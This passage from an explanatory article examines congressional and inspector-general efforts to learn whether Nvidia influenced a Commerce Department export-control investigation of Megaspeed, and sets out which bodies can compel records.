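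The two House Democrats, Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked whether Commerce had allowed a company linked to the administration "to interfere with enforcement activity", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Their question came closest to the central issue. BIS and Nvidia gave Reuters their usual general defences, and neither addressed what Kessler told Teter.

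In the same Reuters report, a Commerce official supported the Times's account of the emails, though the official may have been one of the newspaper's sources. In the official's slightly milder version, Nvidia cited Kessler's permission to communicate with the agents, which does not necessarily mean permission to discuss the state of the case.

Warren and Coons made the most specific request for documents, asking the government to preserve Teter's August 2025 correspondence with Kessler, records of his reported call about the detained Megaspeed executive, and anything on the "transfer, suspension, or termination" of Commerce's investigation. Those records could show whether the contact led to the case's move to the Justice Department. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal focused mainly on the fee Trump attached to H200 sales. In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they cited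 the suspended Megaspeed case as a reason to worry about how carefully Commerce checks Chinese buyers.

### The case against Commerce

Some critics fault Commerce without relying on the affair or Teter's emails. In the title of its *TIMELINE*, published on 1 December, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen accused Lutnick's department of having "mishandled" the chip-smuggling scandal. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that "the real scandal here is the lack of enforcement of export controls", the Milwaukee Sun reported. He pointed out that Commerce had known about the concerns over Megaspeed for nearly a year.

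Commerce says it enforces the rules aggressively and by the book. Its penalties and prosecutions show that it does enforce them, but they don't explain why it took until November 2026 to blacklist Megaspeed. McGuire's complaint is strongest on this delay. Still, Commerce could have mishandled the case, by being slow or too anxious about relations with China, without anyone at Nvidia having asked for a favour.

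Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked the inspector general's office on 2 December to extend its review. She wants it to examine whether Lutnick directed Kessler to intervene in the Megaspeed investigation on Nvidia's behalf, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). She also asked whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, had influenced the department's conduct over Nvidia. No public evidence shows that Lutnick gave Kessler such an order, but the question is a good one because somebody at Commerce reportedly did change how the agents could deal with Nvidia.

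### Who can force the release of records

A letter from a member of Congress is only a request. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, but its majority controls that power. Republicans held the majority in 2026, so the Democrats who had asked Nvidia the most direct questions could not compel it to answer.

The Democrats have one advantage under the Export Control Reform Act, which requires Commerce to make information it obtains under the export rules available to the relevant committees if the chair or senior minority member requests it. Meeks and Warren are the senior minority members of committees that oversee export controls. The provision probably applies more clearly to Nvidia's sales records than to Kessler's emails to his own staff, and a minority member has no easy way to enforce it if Commerce refuses.

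A congressional subpoena is easier to enforce against a company than against a cabinet secretary. If Nvidia defied one, the House or Senate could refer it to the Justice Department for criminal contempt. Lutnick would face the same procedure, but the department seldom prosecutes an official who withholds information on the president's instructions. Nvidia could claim privilege over Teter's internal legal advice, but it would have difficulty doing so for emails he sent to government agents.

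The inspector general may be the best placed to find out what happened inside Commerce. By law, the office can see the department's records, and the Secretary generally cannot block its work. It can also subpoena documents from outsiders such as Nvidia, though it cannot normally force them to testify. But the office is less independent than it should be, because the person performing the inspector general's duties, Duane Townsend, is a senior Commerce official. The office had announced a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips, but that review probably did not clearly cover Lutnick's conduct, since Lofgren asked the office to look at it.

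Prosecutors have the strongest powers, because a grand jury can demand both documents and testimony. But grand jury proceedings are secret, so the public might learn almost nothing from a thorough inquiry that ended without charges. The Justice Department is also poorly placed to judge the transfer, since, according to the Times, it asked for the pause.

Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" the matter involving Jensen Huang. Stanciuc quoted him the same day as saying, "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong". At the start of December, Public Trust Tracker noted that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation of Huang. Two weeks after his remark, Trump was saying that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. A full investigation of Nvidia's dealings with Commerce would be unlikely to finish that quickly. His 9 November remark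 may have referred to counterintelligence work on Alice Huang, or he may have been speaking loosely. It is weak evidence that anyone at the FBI is examining Teter's contact with the agents.

The SEC can also subpoena Nvidia, but its reported inquiry concerns what the company told investors. The directors' committee can read Nvidia's emails and question its staff, but it has no power over Commerce, so it could establish why Nvidia approached Kessler but might not learn what he did next.

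The House committees have the least time because their subpoenas expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, seventeen days after Lutnick's interview. Whoever controls the committees after that will have to decide whether to issue new subpoenas.
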